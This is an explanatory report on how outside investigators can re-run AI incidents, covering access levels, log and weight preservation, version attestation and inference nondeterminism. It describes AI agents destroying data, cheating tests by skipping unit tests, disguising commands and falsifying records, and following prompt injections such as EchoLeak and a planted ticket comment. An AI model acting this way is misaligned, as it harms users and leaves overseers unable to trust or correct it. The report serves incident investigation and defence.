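# Secure access programmes for re-simulating AI incidents: on-site access and grey-box and white-box APIs

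## What re-simulating an AI incident means, and why outsiders need access

Re-simulating an AI incident means running the model involved again, in its original environment or a reconstruction of it, to find out why it acted as it did. An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted against its instructions in a way that could have caused harm. The model's developer can attempt this if it has kept the right version of the model and the right records. Outsiders usually cannot, because developers keep their leading closed models on their own servers, and the related records contain trade secrets and customers' data. A secure access programme lets an outside investigator do the work on the developer's premises or through a restricted programming interface (API), while the model stays on the developer's servers.

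In a hypothetical incident, a company asks a coding agent to free up space in its test database before a release. Overnight, the agent deletes three years of customer records from the live database.

The company's "agent" consists of several pieces of software. The model is the trained network that takes in and produces text. The scaffold is the ordinary program around it, which assembles the model's input, picks the commands out of its output and executes them. The commands run through tools, in this case a terminal, a database client and the company's ticket system. The runtime environment comprises the scaffold, the tools, the system prompt (the standing instructions), the files, the network and the sampling settings. The transcript is the record of the run. It contains the prompts, the chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it acts), and every tool call and result.

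The transcript leaves little doubt about what the agent did, but it doesn't establish why. At step 30 the agent read a batch of tickets, at step 44 it ran a delete command on a machine called db-main-2, and at step 45 it reported the space as freed. It may have mistaken db-main-2 for the test machine, which has nearly the same name. It may have followed a comment planted in one of the tickets, which told maintenance scripts to purge old customer tables (a prompt injection). Or it may have recognised that the records were live and that nobody wanted them gone, and deleted them because that was the fastest way to meet the target. The company can deal with the first problem by choosing better names and the second by filtering its tickets. The third would also affect the developer and every other customer, because the model would be knowingly doing what its users don't want.

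### Reading, re-running, looking inside

Investigators can start by reading the log. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues strongly that only the log shows how and why an agent achieved its benchmark score, and that reading it takes far fewer resources than running more evaluations. Sometimes the log is enough to explain an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping unit tests. If the deletion agent had written that this was the live database but that the check only measured free space, the inquiry would be nearly over.

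Often the agent will have written nothing of the kind, and a delete command alone is consistent with all three explanations. What the agent did write can also mislead. Ezell and colleagues note that written reasoning does not always reflect what produced the action, and that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. Tool calls can mislead too. In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though all the disguising they saw was small in scale. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, adds that current agents still conceal things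 badly and leave plenty of evidence, but argues that anyone treating an agent as a possible adversary should handle its transcript as untrusted input.

Another approach is to re-run the model. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this to score how well a reviewer can diagnose a failed agent run. The reviewer names one step and proposes a different action for it. The system then resets the environment to its exact state just before that step, executes the replacement, shows the agent the result and lets the agent carry on alone. It repeats this several times because a model normally picks its words partly at random, so one replay proves little. The reviewer's score is the fraction of replays in which the agent completes the task.

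In the deletion case, an investigator could start fifty runs from step 30 with the planted comment in place and fifty with it removed. If the agent deletes live records in 38 runs of the first batch and 2 of the second, the comment is a large part of the explanation. If the two rates are the same, the investigator could next try giving db-main-2 an unambiguous name. These rates measure what the model tends to do in that situation, which is a little different from what caused the deletion in the original incident. They are still evidence that rereading the transcript can't provide, and the investigator can only get them with the model and scaffold from the incident and a database restored to its state at step 30.

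Looking inside the model is the most ambitious option. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations, and researchers can train a small classifier (a probe) to read particular information from them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) give the example of a tester who worries that a chatbot panders to users' politics. Examples of fair answers are only limited evidence that it doesn't. It would be much stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had said they were conservative or liberal. Similarly, an investigator could train a probe to distinguish live databases from test ones and apply it at step 44. A clear reading of "live" would be evidence against the mix-up, though it wouldn't show that the model used the information.

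The reliability of such readings is disputed, and Casper and colleagues themselves call the methods imperfect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, recommends that investigators begin with logs. It describes examining a model's internals as unlikely to be practical soon, because researchers disagree about how reliable the tools are and the access they require raises trade-secret and security concerns. The doubts about reliability hardly apply to re-running an incident, which doesn't require interpreting the activations, but the trade-secret and security concerns apply to both methods.

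### Three groups of causes

Ezell and colleagues wanted a systematic way to generate explanations like the three above. They borrowed from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's error back through a chain of causes to the organisation's habits, and sorted the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

*System factors* are the parts of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold. *Contextual factors* are specific to the task, such as unclear instructions, a tool with too many privileges or a web page with false or malicious content. *Cognitive errors* are the failures closest to the harm, and the paper divides them by function into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. Ezell and colleagues say that "cognitive" describes observable flaws in behaviour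 and assumes no human-like mind. System and contextual factors give rise to cognitive errors. The deletion case can involve all three at once. The planted comment is a contextual factor, a scaffold that failed to filter it is a system factor, and treating the comment as an order from the user is a failure of understanding or of decision-making.

The paper then matches each kind of record to the causes it can help identify. User prompts and the outside material the agent read help identify only contextual factors, while change logs and system documentation help identify only system factors. For cognitive errors, the relevant log records are the agent's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps. The only relevant items outside the log are the system's configuration and access to the model, and Ezell and colleagues mark both as useful mainly for reconstructing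 the incident. So an investigator who no longer trusts the written reasoning has little evidence for telling a mistake from a knowing act beyond what the agent did during the incident and what it does when it runs again.

Ezell and colleagues face this problem in their own case study of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant hand over confidential data without the user doing anything. Public sources make the contextual factor clear. For the cognitive factor, they can say only that Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from a trusted user's requests, or may have identified them and complied anyway. To find out which, they ask for detailed logs, reasoning traces, and documentation of Microsoft's defences and the later patch. They don't ask to re-run the model, which suggests they mean that request to be used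 sparingly.

Even people with full access can fail to establish which system factors caused an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users. It later said only that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial, "may have played a part" when combined.

### The proposal, and the case for outsiders

Ezell and colleagues write that understanding an incident may require re-simulating it, which in turn could require sensitive material such as the scaffold's code, or grey-box or white-box access to the model, "with the same model version and runtime environment as in the incident". Such access won't always be warranted, but a severe incident could justify it. They therefore recommend that developers and deployers set up secure access programmes in advance. These could offer on-site access or custom grey-box or white-box APIs, with technical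 support, or joint evaluations like the ones the UK and US government institutes ran on OpenAI's o1 before its release. The proposal is only a few lines long, and it doesn't set a threshold for severity or say who would decide whether an incident had met it. Ezell and colleagues also concede that, without regulation, their recommendations on logging and reporting depend on developers adopting them voluntarily.

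Ezell and colleagues give three reasons not to leave re-simulation to the developer, even though it has the model, the logs and the engineers: it may not use the best available methods of causal analysis, it has poor incentives to publish some of what it finds, and nobody else can check its work. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, add that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the evidence that the party first affected is least able to reach. Their invented example is a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm that deployed the assistant has prompts and tool records and reaches a medium-confidence finding. The regulator has only outputs, so it can show that the assistant behaved harmfully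 but can't tell whether the fault was in the model or in its inputs.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a fuller list of demands on 28 July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack became public. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. It wants these researchers to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. METR's questions go beyond Ezell and colleagues' framework and include whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether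 the model would have gone on to do something worse in other circumstances. Investigators can't answer the last question from a record of the incident, because it concerns circumstances that didn't occur.

This was also a proposal, but work resembling parts of it soon took place. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises that summer. In October Anthropic released *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its own inquiry into a UK government test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. An independent report came out alongside it.

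Developers have not always accepted that outsiders need access to a system's internals. Google, lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Even if it is true, verifying performance does little to help someone who already knows that the system failed and wants to know why.

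### Levels of access

The terms "grey-box" and "white-box" come from software testing. Casper and colleagues adapted them to AI and added two more, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box". A model's weights are the trained numbers that define it, so anyone who copies them has the model. Gradients measure how the output would change if the weights or the input changed slightly. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples.

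| Access | What the investigator can do | In the deletion case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs, nothing more | Re-run the task and count deletions |
| Grey-box | Also see limited internal information, such as token probabilities or some activations | See how probable the delete command was at step 44 |
| De facto white-box | Run any white-box analysis through an interface, without being able to copy the weights | Train the live-or-test probe and apply it |
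| White-box | Work directly with weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune | The same, with no interface in between |
| Outside-the-box | Consult documentation, code, training data, internal test results and staff | Read the scaffold's code; check what the training rewarded |

Grey-box access covers a wide range, and Casper and colleagues describe de facto white-box access as a very light shade of grey. Outside-the-box access is separate from the other types and can be combined with any of them. None of the five terms specifies which version of the model the investigator can access, which matters at least as much for re-simulation. Full white-box access to the current model is a poor substitute for black-box access to the version that deleted the records, along with its scaffold and system prompt.

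Dehghantanha and Homayoun define grey-box and white-box access differently. Their grey-box investigator has the deployment's logs, prompts, document stores and tool-call records but cannot see the model's internals. The typical example is a company that has deployed somebody else's model. In Casper and colleagues' terms, that company has black-box access plus some outside-the-box information. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also include the training data in white-box access, which Casper and colleagues do not. "Grey-box access" in an agreement could therefore mean a folder of logs or a live feed of token probabilities, and an investigator should find out which before signing. From here on, this report uses Casper and colleagues' definitions.

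### How an investigation differs from a test before release

Casper and colleagues wrote about audits, most of which look for problems before they occur, and only part of their argument applies to incidents. Much of their case against black-box testing is that there are too many possible inputs to search, and that an auditor with gradients finds hidden failures far more efficiently. This matters less after an incident, because the investigator already has, or should have, the input that caused the failure. Their warning about explanations still applies, because black-box methods often fail to identify which features of an input caused a decision, and a language model's account of its own decisions tends not to match its actual reasoning.

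An investigator also has to study one past event, whereas a tester can try anything on the newest version of a model. The person looking into the deleted records needs the version that ran that night, which the provider may have since updated or withdrawn without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the system then no longer exists in the form that did the harm, and an outsider usually can't tell. Other evidence is lost or altered at different speeds. Activations may vanish within a single request, the assembled prompt is usually lost unless something recorded it, and a document store changes whenever somebody edits a file. An investigator may also have to defend the findings in court or before a regulator, which requires a documented chain of custody that everyday debugging doesn't need.

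Testing before release also cannot replace investigation afterwards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the agents in that attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, so outsiders could not re-run that model through a public interface.

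## Preserving the model version and its runtime environment

To start the deletion agent again from step 30, an investigator needs the model version that ran that night, the software and files around it, and the exact text it had read by then. The developer has the weights, the company has the database and perhaps the scaffold, and the ticket system may belong to a third firm. Most of this material routinely changes or disappears unless somebody has arranged to keep it.

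### What a re-run needs

Ezell and colleagues drew up a list of records for investigators. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts and went further for security incidents, adding the agent's reads and writes to memory, the chain of delegation behind its task and its messages to other agents. For a re-run, these are the main items:

| Record | With it, an investigator can | Without it |
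|---|---|---|
| Weights and exact version | Run the model that did the damage | Only tests on a different model are possible |
| Full input at each step, with system prompt and written reasoning | Restart the run at any step | The restart rests on a guess about what the model had read |
| Scaffold code | Assemble inputs and execute commands as on the night | A scaffold fault may look like a model fault |
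| Sampling settings and seeds | Use the original degree of randomness, and try for the identical text | Measured rates may not apply to the incident; without seeds, identical text is largely a matter of luck |
| Tool versions, calls and results | Give the agent the same answers to the same calls | A faulty tool may look like a bad decision |
| Snapshots of files and databases | Let the agent act again and take new paths | The re-run is stuck at the agent's first new action |
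| Retrieval stores and agent memory | Repeat the searches that fed the model | Nobody can test whether a poisoned or outdated entry was the cause |
| Identities, permissions and messages between agents | Recreate who could do what, and on whose orders | The origin of an instruction may stay unknown |

The model's full input at a given step can differ from the message history. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes how the company's programming interface can clear old tool results and old reasoning from the model's context during a run. The interface can also condense a long conversation. If it had cleared the tickets before step 44, the agent would not have had the planted comment in its context when it deleted the records. An investigator who restarted the agent at that step with the complete message history would then be testing it on an input it never received.

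For memory and reference documents, Pustozerova and colleagues would accept a version number if the source has proper versioning, but want a full copy if it doesn't or if the agent itself can write to it. Ezell and colleagues also ask for the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They suggest asking users to volunteer relevant details about their own machines, including browser settings and installed software libraries.

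A model's name may not identify its version. Providers sell dated versions, but also accept undated names that can later point to a newer version. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asks what the name gpt-5-mini will refer to once OpenAI shuts down the dated version behind it. An investigator whose log contains only the undated name would likewise have to find out which version it referred to at the time of the incident.

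Saved sampling settings can become unusable. In October 2026, Anthropic removed temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and two related settings from the newest version of its API. A request that includes any of them now returns an error. Re-running an older incident at its original temperature requires either an earlier version of the API, if the model still accepts the setting there, or a special API.

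### What disappears first

Digital forensics has a long-standing rule that investigators should collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapted it to AI systems and ranked nine layers of evidence, from the most volatile to the most stable:

1. Accelerator memory, which holds the activations and the key-value cache (intermediate results that save the chip from reprocessing earlier text).
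2. The assembled context window, meaning everything the model received for one request.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit.
4. The ordinary memory of the machines that run the serving software and the agent framework.
5. Serving and inference logs.
6. Retrieval stores, the document collections that the agent can search.
7. Stored agent traces and agent memory.
8. Model checkpoints and weights.
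9. Training data, and the records of how the developer produced the model.

Investigators cannot count on recovering the items at the top of this list after an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovery from accelerator memory "largely aspirational" with current tools. Logs and traces are easier to recover, but they exist only where someone had turned on recording.

Losing the activations matters much less for re-simulation, though, than their place at the top suggests. An investigator who has the weights and the full input can recompute them, apart from small numerical differences. Storing them would also take a lot of space. In a hypothetical model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte numbers per layer, one set of activations takes up about 1.3 megabytes per token (a word or piece of a word). A transcript of 100,000 tokens would need about 131 gigabytes, while its text fits into less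 than one gigabyte. The effort is better spent on preserving the context window, because nobody can recompute a lost input.

The order also explains why the harmed party often lacks the most useful evidence, a problem Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the "volatility reachability inversion". The weights and training data last longest and are often the best evidence of where a behaviour came from, but they usually stay with the developer. The company that suffered the harm is closer to the prompts, tool calls and documents, but these are quickly lost, and it has them only if it set up logging before the incident.

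### The financial adviser's agent

Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow their invented financial-adviser case through the stages of an investigation. An advisory firm runs an assistant on another company's model. The assistant has a system prompt, a retrieval store, customer histories and a transaction tool with policy checks. After several weeks of promoting the fraudulent product, it triggers an unauthorised transaction. The possible causes are poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted entry in the retrieval store, a prompt injection, a model update and a weakness in how transactions are authorised.

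The provider takes signed snapshots of the weights and the fine-tuning data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples. The firm freezes its retrieval store and exports its logs with hashes and time-stamps. It finds that the suspicious entry in the store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that the policy checks ran as configured. These findings make two of the explanations less likely but don't establish the right one. The regulator has transcripts and the version names others reported to it. Using a surrogate, a model that imitates the original, it can show that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but not what caused it. It later learns that the provider has already updated the model. The firm's final report combines its findings with the provider's and grades each claim as high, medium or low confidence based on the access used to support it.

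The grades are part of an invented story, and I would not read the provider's "high" as a measurement. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for attributing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. The provider also has a stake in the answer. The update also causes a problem for the firm, although the paper mentions it only in connection with the regulator. The firm has no way of knowing which version of the model answered when it tested the store entry. If it was the updated version, the failure to reproduce the behaviour is weak evidence about the entry.

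### Model version attestation

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's name for the missing safeguard is model version attestation: a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context that produced it. They list it as an open problem. Several designs from 2026 contain the necessary parts, which fit together like this:

1. *Hash the files.* A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, the digest, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different digest. In the design in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the processor hashes the weights, the serving software, the prompt template and the security-critical settings when the system starts.
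2. *Sign and time-stamp the result.* The processor signs the combined digest with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The signature also covers the time and a number used only once, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. An outside verifier compares the digests with a list that the operator published beforehand.
3. *Bind it to the output.* The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup. For each answer, it then signs a statement that ties the model's digest, the input and the system prompt to the output.
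4. *Store the statement where changes will show.* In a hash chain, each record contains the digest of the one before it, so anyone who deletes or reorders records breaks the chain.
5. *Check it when access is given.* Before the re-run, the investigator hashes the weights and configuration that the developer has loaded and compares the digests with those in the signed statement for step 44.

Without the signed statement for the original output, the final comparison proves very little. A matching digest shows that two files are identical, but not that the file was in use on the night of the incident, because a provider could hash one model and serve another. The developer's signature adds only the developer's word, and Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such a receipt comes from the party whose cheating the check is supposed to detect. Trusted hardware, a sealed area of the processor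 that the operator can't read or alter, replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chip's manufacturer, its firmware and its resistance to side-channel attacks.

A hash also does not prove that a record is true. If a tool returned a false result, the digest of that result is still valid. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) acknowledges that signed packages of agent records do not by themselves prove that the records are true or that the software ran honestly. Time-stamps do not prove truth either. They can show that a record existed before a certain time, as *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains. Investigators found falsified records in the OpenAI incident, so this is a practical concern. A deleted file cannot be recovered from its digest.

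*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system, built on a rented Nvidia H100, that checks the weights, tokenizer and configuration against fixed digests before loading them. It also writes every disclosure of a user's data to a tamper-evident log before the data leaves, which slowed an agent benchmark by about 0.5%. *KNOX* (2026) describes signed statements for every step of an agent's run, including each model call and sub-task. The narrower *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026) seals a captured set of messages between agents with a digest and a signed receipt, which an investigator can verify offline.

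Song tries to avoid the need for trusted hardware. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and later proves that a response is consistent with them without revealing them. The prototype took about 450 seconds on a GPU to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, though checking a proof takes about ten milliseconds. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass the check. This is enough to catch a provider that has switched entirely to a cheaper model, but Song's guarantee does not cover small tampering or the truth of tool results.

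An investigator with access to the weights can also test a log, even if nobody set up attestation beforehand. The method in *DiFR* (2025) runs the logged text through the model again and checks, for each token, whether the model would have produced it. At temperature zero, where a model always outputs its most probable token, this needs only the weights and the input. At other temperatures it also needs the provider's sampling procedure and synchronised random seeds, so seeds are worth saving even if an identical re-run proves impossible. An investigator on the developer's premises could run this check on a closed model, which customers can't do.

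*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could fool checks that compare activations instead of tokens by writing any text it liked and then computing matching activations.

### How long the logs last

At the two largest American developers, API traffic logs mostly last about a month. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Its retrieval stores remain until the customer deletes them, the containers in which agents run code disappear when they expire, and key-value caches last at most 24 hours. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives 30 days as the normal limit for API inputs and outputs, but the company's December 2026 documentation states that it retains no conversation content by default, except for its most capable models,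 which require 30 days' retention. Anthropic can keep content flagged by its automated systems for up to two years.

Thirty days is a short time to keep logs. The financial adviser's agent misbehaved for several weeks before the unauthorised transaction, so the earliest conversations might have been gone by the time anyone asked for them. Pustozerova and colleagues note that even the six-month minimum that EU law sets for some logs may run out before anyone recognises a gradual attack. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs for a default period and extend it once an investigation looks necessary. For agents in riskier settings, such as those that help with financial decisions, they recommend longer storage from the outset. This seems right to me, but it only works if somebody notices the incident and orders the logs to be preserved before the default period ends.

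Under a zero-retention contract, the developer stores no prompts or responses after returning the answer, so it may have nothing to freeze. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may then be impossible. Since June 2026, Anthropic has generally not offered such terms for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) took the opposite position in August, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported the difference.

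It didn't last long. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced that eligible customers could keep the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, while automated systems look for misuse. OpenAI's scheme also leaves the content with the customer, who can choose to share it for an investigation. For re-simulation, this is better than having no logs, but one company now holds the weights and another holds the transcript, so the investigator needs both to cooperate, and the customer's own instructions may have caused the incident.

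Customers have good reason to want this control, because a transcript detailed enough for a re-run contains whatever the agent read, which may include medical files, legal advice or working passwords. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate what a company should record from what it should disclose, and warn that an attacker could provoke an incident to force confidential material into a report.

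Shiina and colleagues demonstrate one way around the problem. In their test, which used invented data, a web page tricked an agent into sending a user's secret to an outside address. The user gave the provider only a summary of the incident. A second AI agent then read the saved messages inside a sealed environment and identified the malicious instruction as the cause, without repeating the secret. This single demonstration involved reading a record, not re-running the agent, but the same environment could in principle be used for a re-run.

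Storage costs are easier to contain, because text is cheap to keep and a company needs a full copy of a database only where the agent could change it. However, deleting old records complicates the hash chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires that enough of the chain survive for others to verify the rest, and refers to the literature on secure logging for the method. A company could, for instance, delete the text and keep the digests.

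### Retired models

Logs are of limited use if the model is no longer available. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to the model fail after retirement (*Model deprecations*). It retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in the model's version name. OpenAI's standard API stops accepting requests to a model once the model reaches its shutdown date, which is scheduled for 11 December 2026 for the dated version of GPT-5.

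A developer can retire a model without deleting its weights. In November 2025, Anthropic pledged in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything seen at other labs. Claude Opus 3, which was retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full deprecation process under these commitments.

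Anthropic calls keeping the weights a low-cost step. Serving old models to the public is more expensive, because cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served. An access programme avoids most of that expense because it only has to load one old model for one team for a few weeks.

The pledge has gaps that matter for incidents. It covers weights but not the serving software, system prompts or scaffolds used with them. It also excludes internal models without significant use, which could include a half-trained version that misbehaved during a test. A developer can also keep a model without letting anyone run it, as OpenAI did when it locked away the main model in its incident.

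### Services that nobody can save

An agent that browses the web or calls other companies' services depends on systems that neither the developer nor the customer controls. Their operators change them without notice, other users alter their contents, and the agent's own actions may have changed them too. According to OpenAI's documentation, data sent to such services falls under those services' own retention policies. Connecting the re-run to the live service is rarely a solution, because the service has changed since the incident and the agent might repeat the damage.

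Recorded responses are the simplest substitute. The investigator answers each of the agent's calls with whatever the service returned the first time. This works until the agent makes a call it didn't make originally, which is likely if the investigator has changed anything. For a public web page, the investigator may be able to use an archived copy from the time of the incident. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports link to archived copies of a tool's public documentation and policies, which would help an investigator rebuild the tool as it was. For anything interactive, somebody has to build a mock service that behaves enough like the original, and the investigator then has to consider whether a different result came from the agent or from the mock service.

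The outside service can at least help establish what happened. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which the service that receives a call signs a receipt for it, so the record does not depend on the agent or its operator. The scheme can't distinguish an agent that did nothing from one that used services outside the scheme, and the operator of the receipt log can withhold receipts. In the deletion case, a receipt from the ticket system could confirm that the agent fetched the tickets at step 30. The investigator would still need a copy of the tickets, including the planted comment, to rerun that step.

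## Why a re-run differs from the original, and how to measure it

A re-run of the deletion agent from step 30 may go differently from the original even if everything needed to restart it has survived. The agent might ask the user for confirmation, or delete the records at step 39 instead of step 44. Before drawing conclusions from such a difference, the investigator needs to know how much two runs differ when nobody has changed anything.

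### Where the differences come from

Some of the variation is deliberate. At each position in the text, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the serving software turns the scores into a choice. Most modern serving software, according to *DiFR*, adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

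Here ℓ is the score, g is noise generated from a random seed, and T is the temperature. At temperature zero the noise drops out, and with a saved seed the noise is the same every time. In either case the same input should produce the same text, but often it doesn't.

The remaining variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model performs an enormous number of additions per token, and the graphics processor (GPU) divides them among its cores in whatever way is fastest.

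Batching is the main reason the same input can produce slightly different scores. A server processes many customers' requests together, the size of the batch depends on traffic, and the GPU's programs (kernels) split their sums differently for different batch sizes. The deletion agent's scores at step 44 therefore depended very slightly on how many other people were using the service at that moment. People often blame the unpredictable order in which the GPU's cores finish, but Thinking Machines Lab shows that this is mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives identical bits every time.

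Besides batching, software and hardware can also make a re-run differ. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found that an Nvidia H100 could give different outputs when the same request was run repeatedly on its own. Switching off one component of the default software stopped this. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both variations disappeared on that test when the model calculated with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.

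Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which routes each token through only a few of many sub-networks. These "experts" can have limited capacity, so a token's route may depend on the other requests in the batch, as *DiFR* notes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mention another kind of routing, in which the provider silently sends a request to a different model. Repeating the run would not correct for this, because the difference would come from a change of model rather than from noise.

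Finally, the tools may give different answers, and these changes can be far larger than a rounding error. For example, a new ticket may have arrived, a search engine may have updated its index, or a command that took two seconds may now time out.

### How one token changes the rest

A rounding error usually has no effect on the text, but it can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so one reversal can change the rest of the text.

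Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". By the 1,000th token there were 80 different answers, and the most common one occurred 78 times.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured the drift on a smaller model. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again under ordinary batching, and compared the outputs. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most had almost no matching text.

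An agent has more opportunities to diverge, because a changed command also changes what the tools return. One of the incidents that Anthropic examined in its September 2026 assessment has a transcript of 1,881 actions. If each action had an independent 99.9% chance of matching on a re-run, the chance that all of them matched would be

$$0.999^{1881} \approx 0.15$$

or about 15%. And 99.9% may be generous. When Qi and colleagues changed only the arrangement of the batch, 2 of 188 test queries produced a different tool call. At that rate, the chance of matching 1,881 actions in a row would be about two in a billion. Real actions aren't independent and those models were much smaller than Anthropic's, so neither figure is a forecast, but a long run is unlikely to repeat itself by luck.

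Investigators also have to decide what counts as a match. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) lists several levels of comparison: the final decision, the set of tools used, their order, the arguments of each call, and the results returned. A re-run of the deletion case could use the same tools in the same order and still be harmless if the delete command named the test machine. A match in this case therefore depends on the arguments, and hardly at all on the wording of the agent's closing message.

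### Deterministic inference

The technical remedy is deterministic inference. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines this roughly as requiring that two requests with the same model, set-up, prompt and starting state of the random number generator give bit-for-bit identical scores at every output position that both reach, whatever else the server is doing.

Thinking Machines Lab achieved this for its Qwen test by making the kernels batch-invariant, so that each request's sums run in the same order at any batch size. It had to rewrite normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones). Attention was the hardest to rewrite. A GPU normally splits a long text into as many equal pieces as suits its workload. The new version fixes the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.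 With the new kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

This made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller 8-billion-parameter model, generating 1,000 short sequences took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presented a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program. Gond and colleagues found that this mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36% on large offline workloads. In another test, one request that needed determinism forced ten others onto the slow kernels, and the server's output fell by 56%.

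Later designs slow only the requests that need protection. Gond and colleagues generate tokens the fast way, recompute them in groups of fixed size, and discard everything from the first mismatch onwards. With one protected request among eleven, this ran within 3% of full speed. Qi and colleagues keep the batch size and the protected request's place in the batch fixed, and let the other requests change. Their faster variant added less than 1% to ordinary response times, but it doesn't guarantee the same result at a different batch size.

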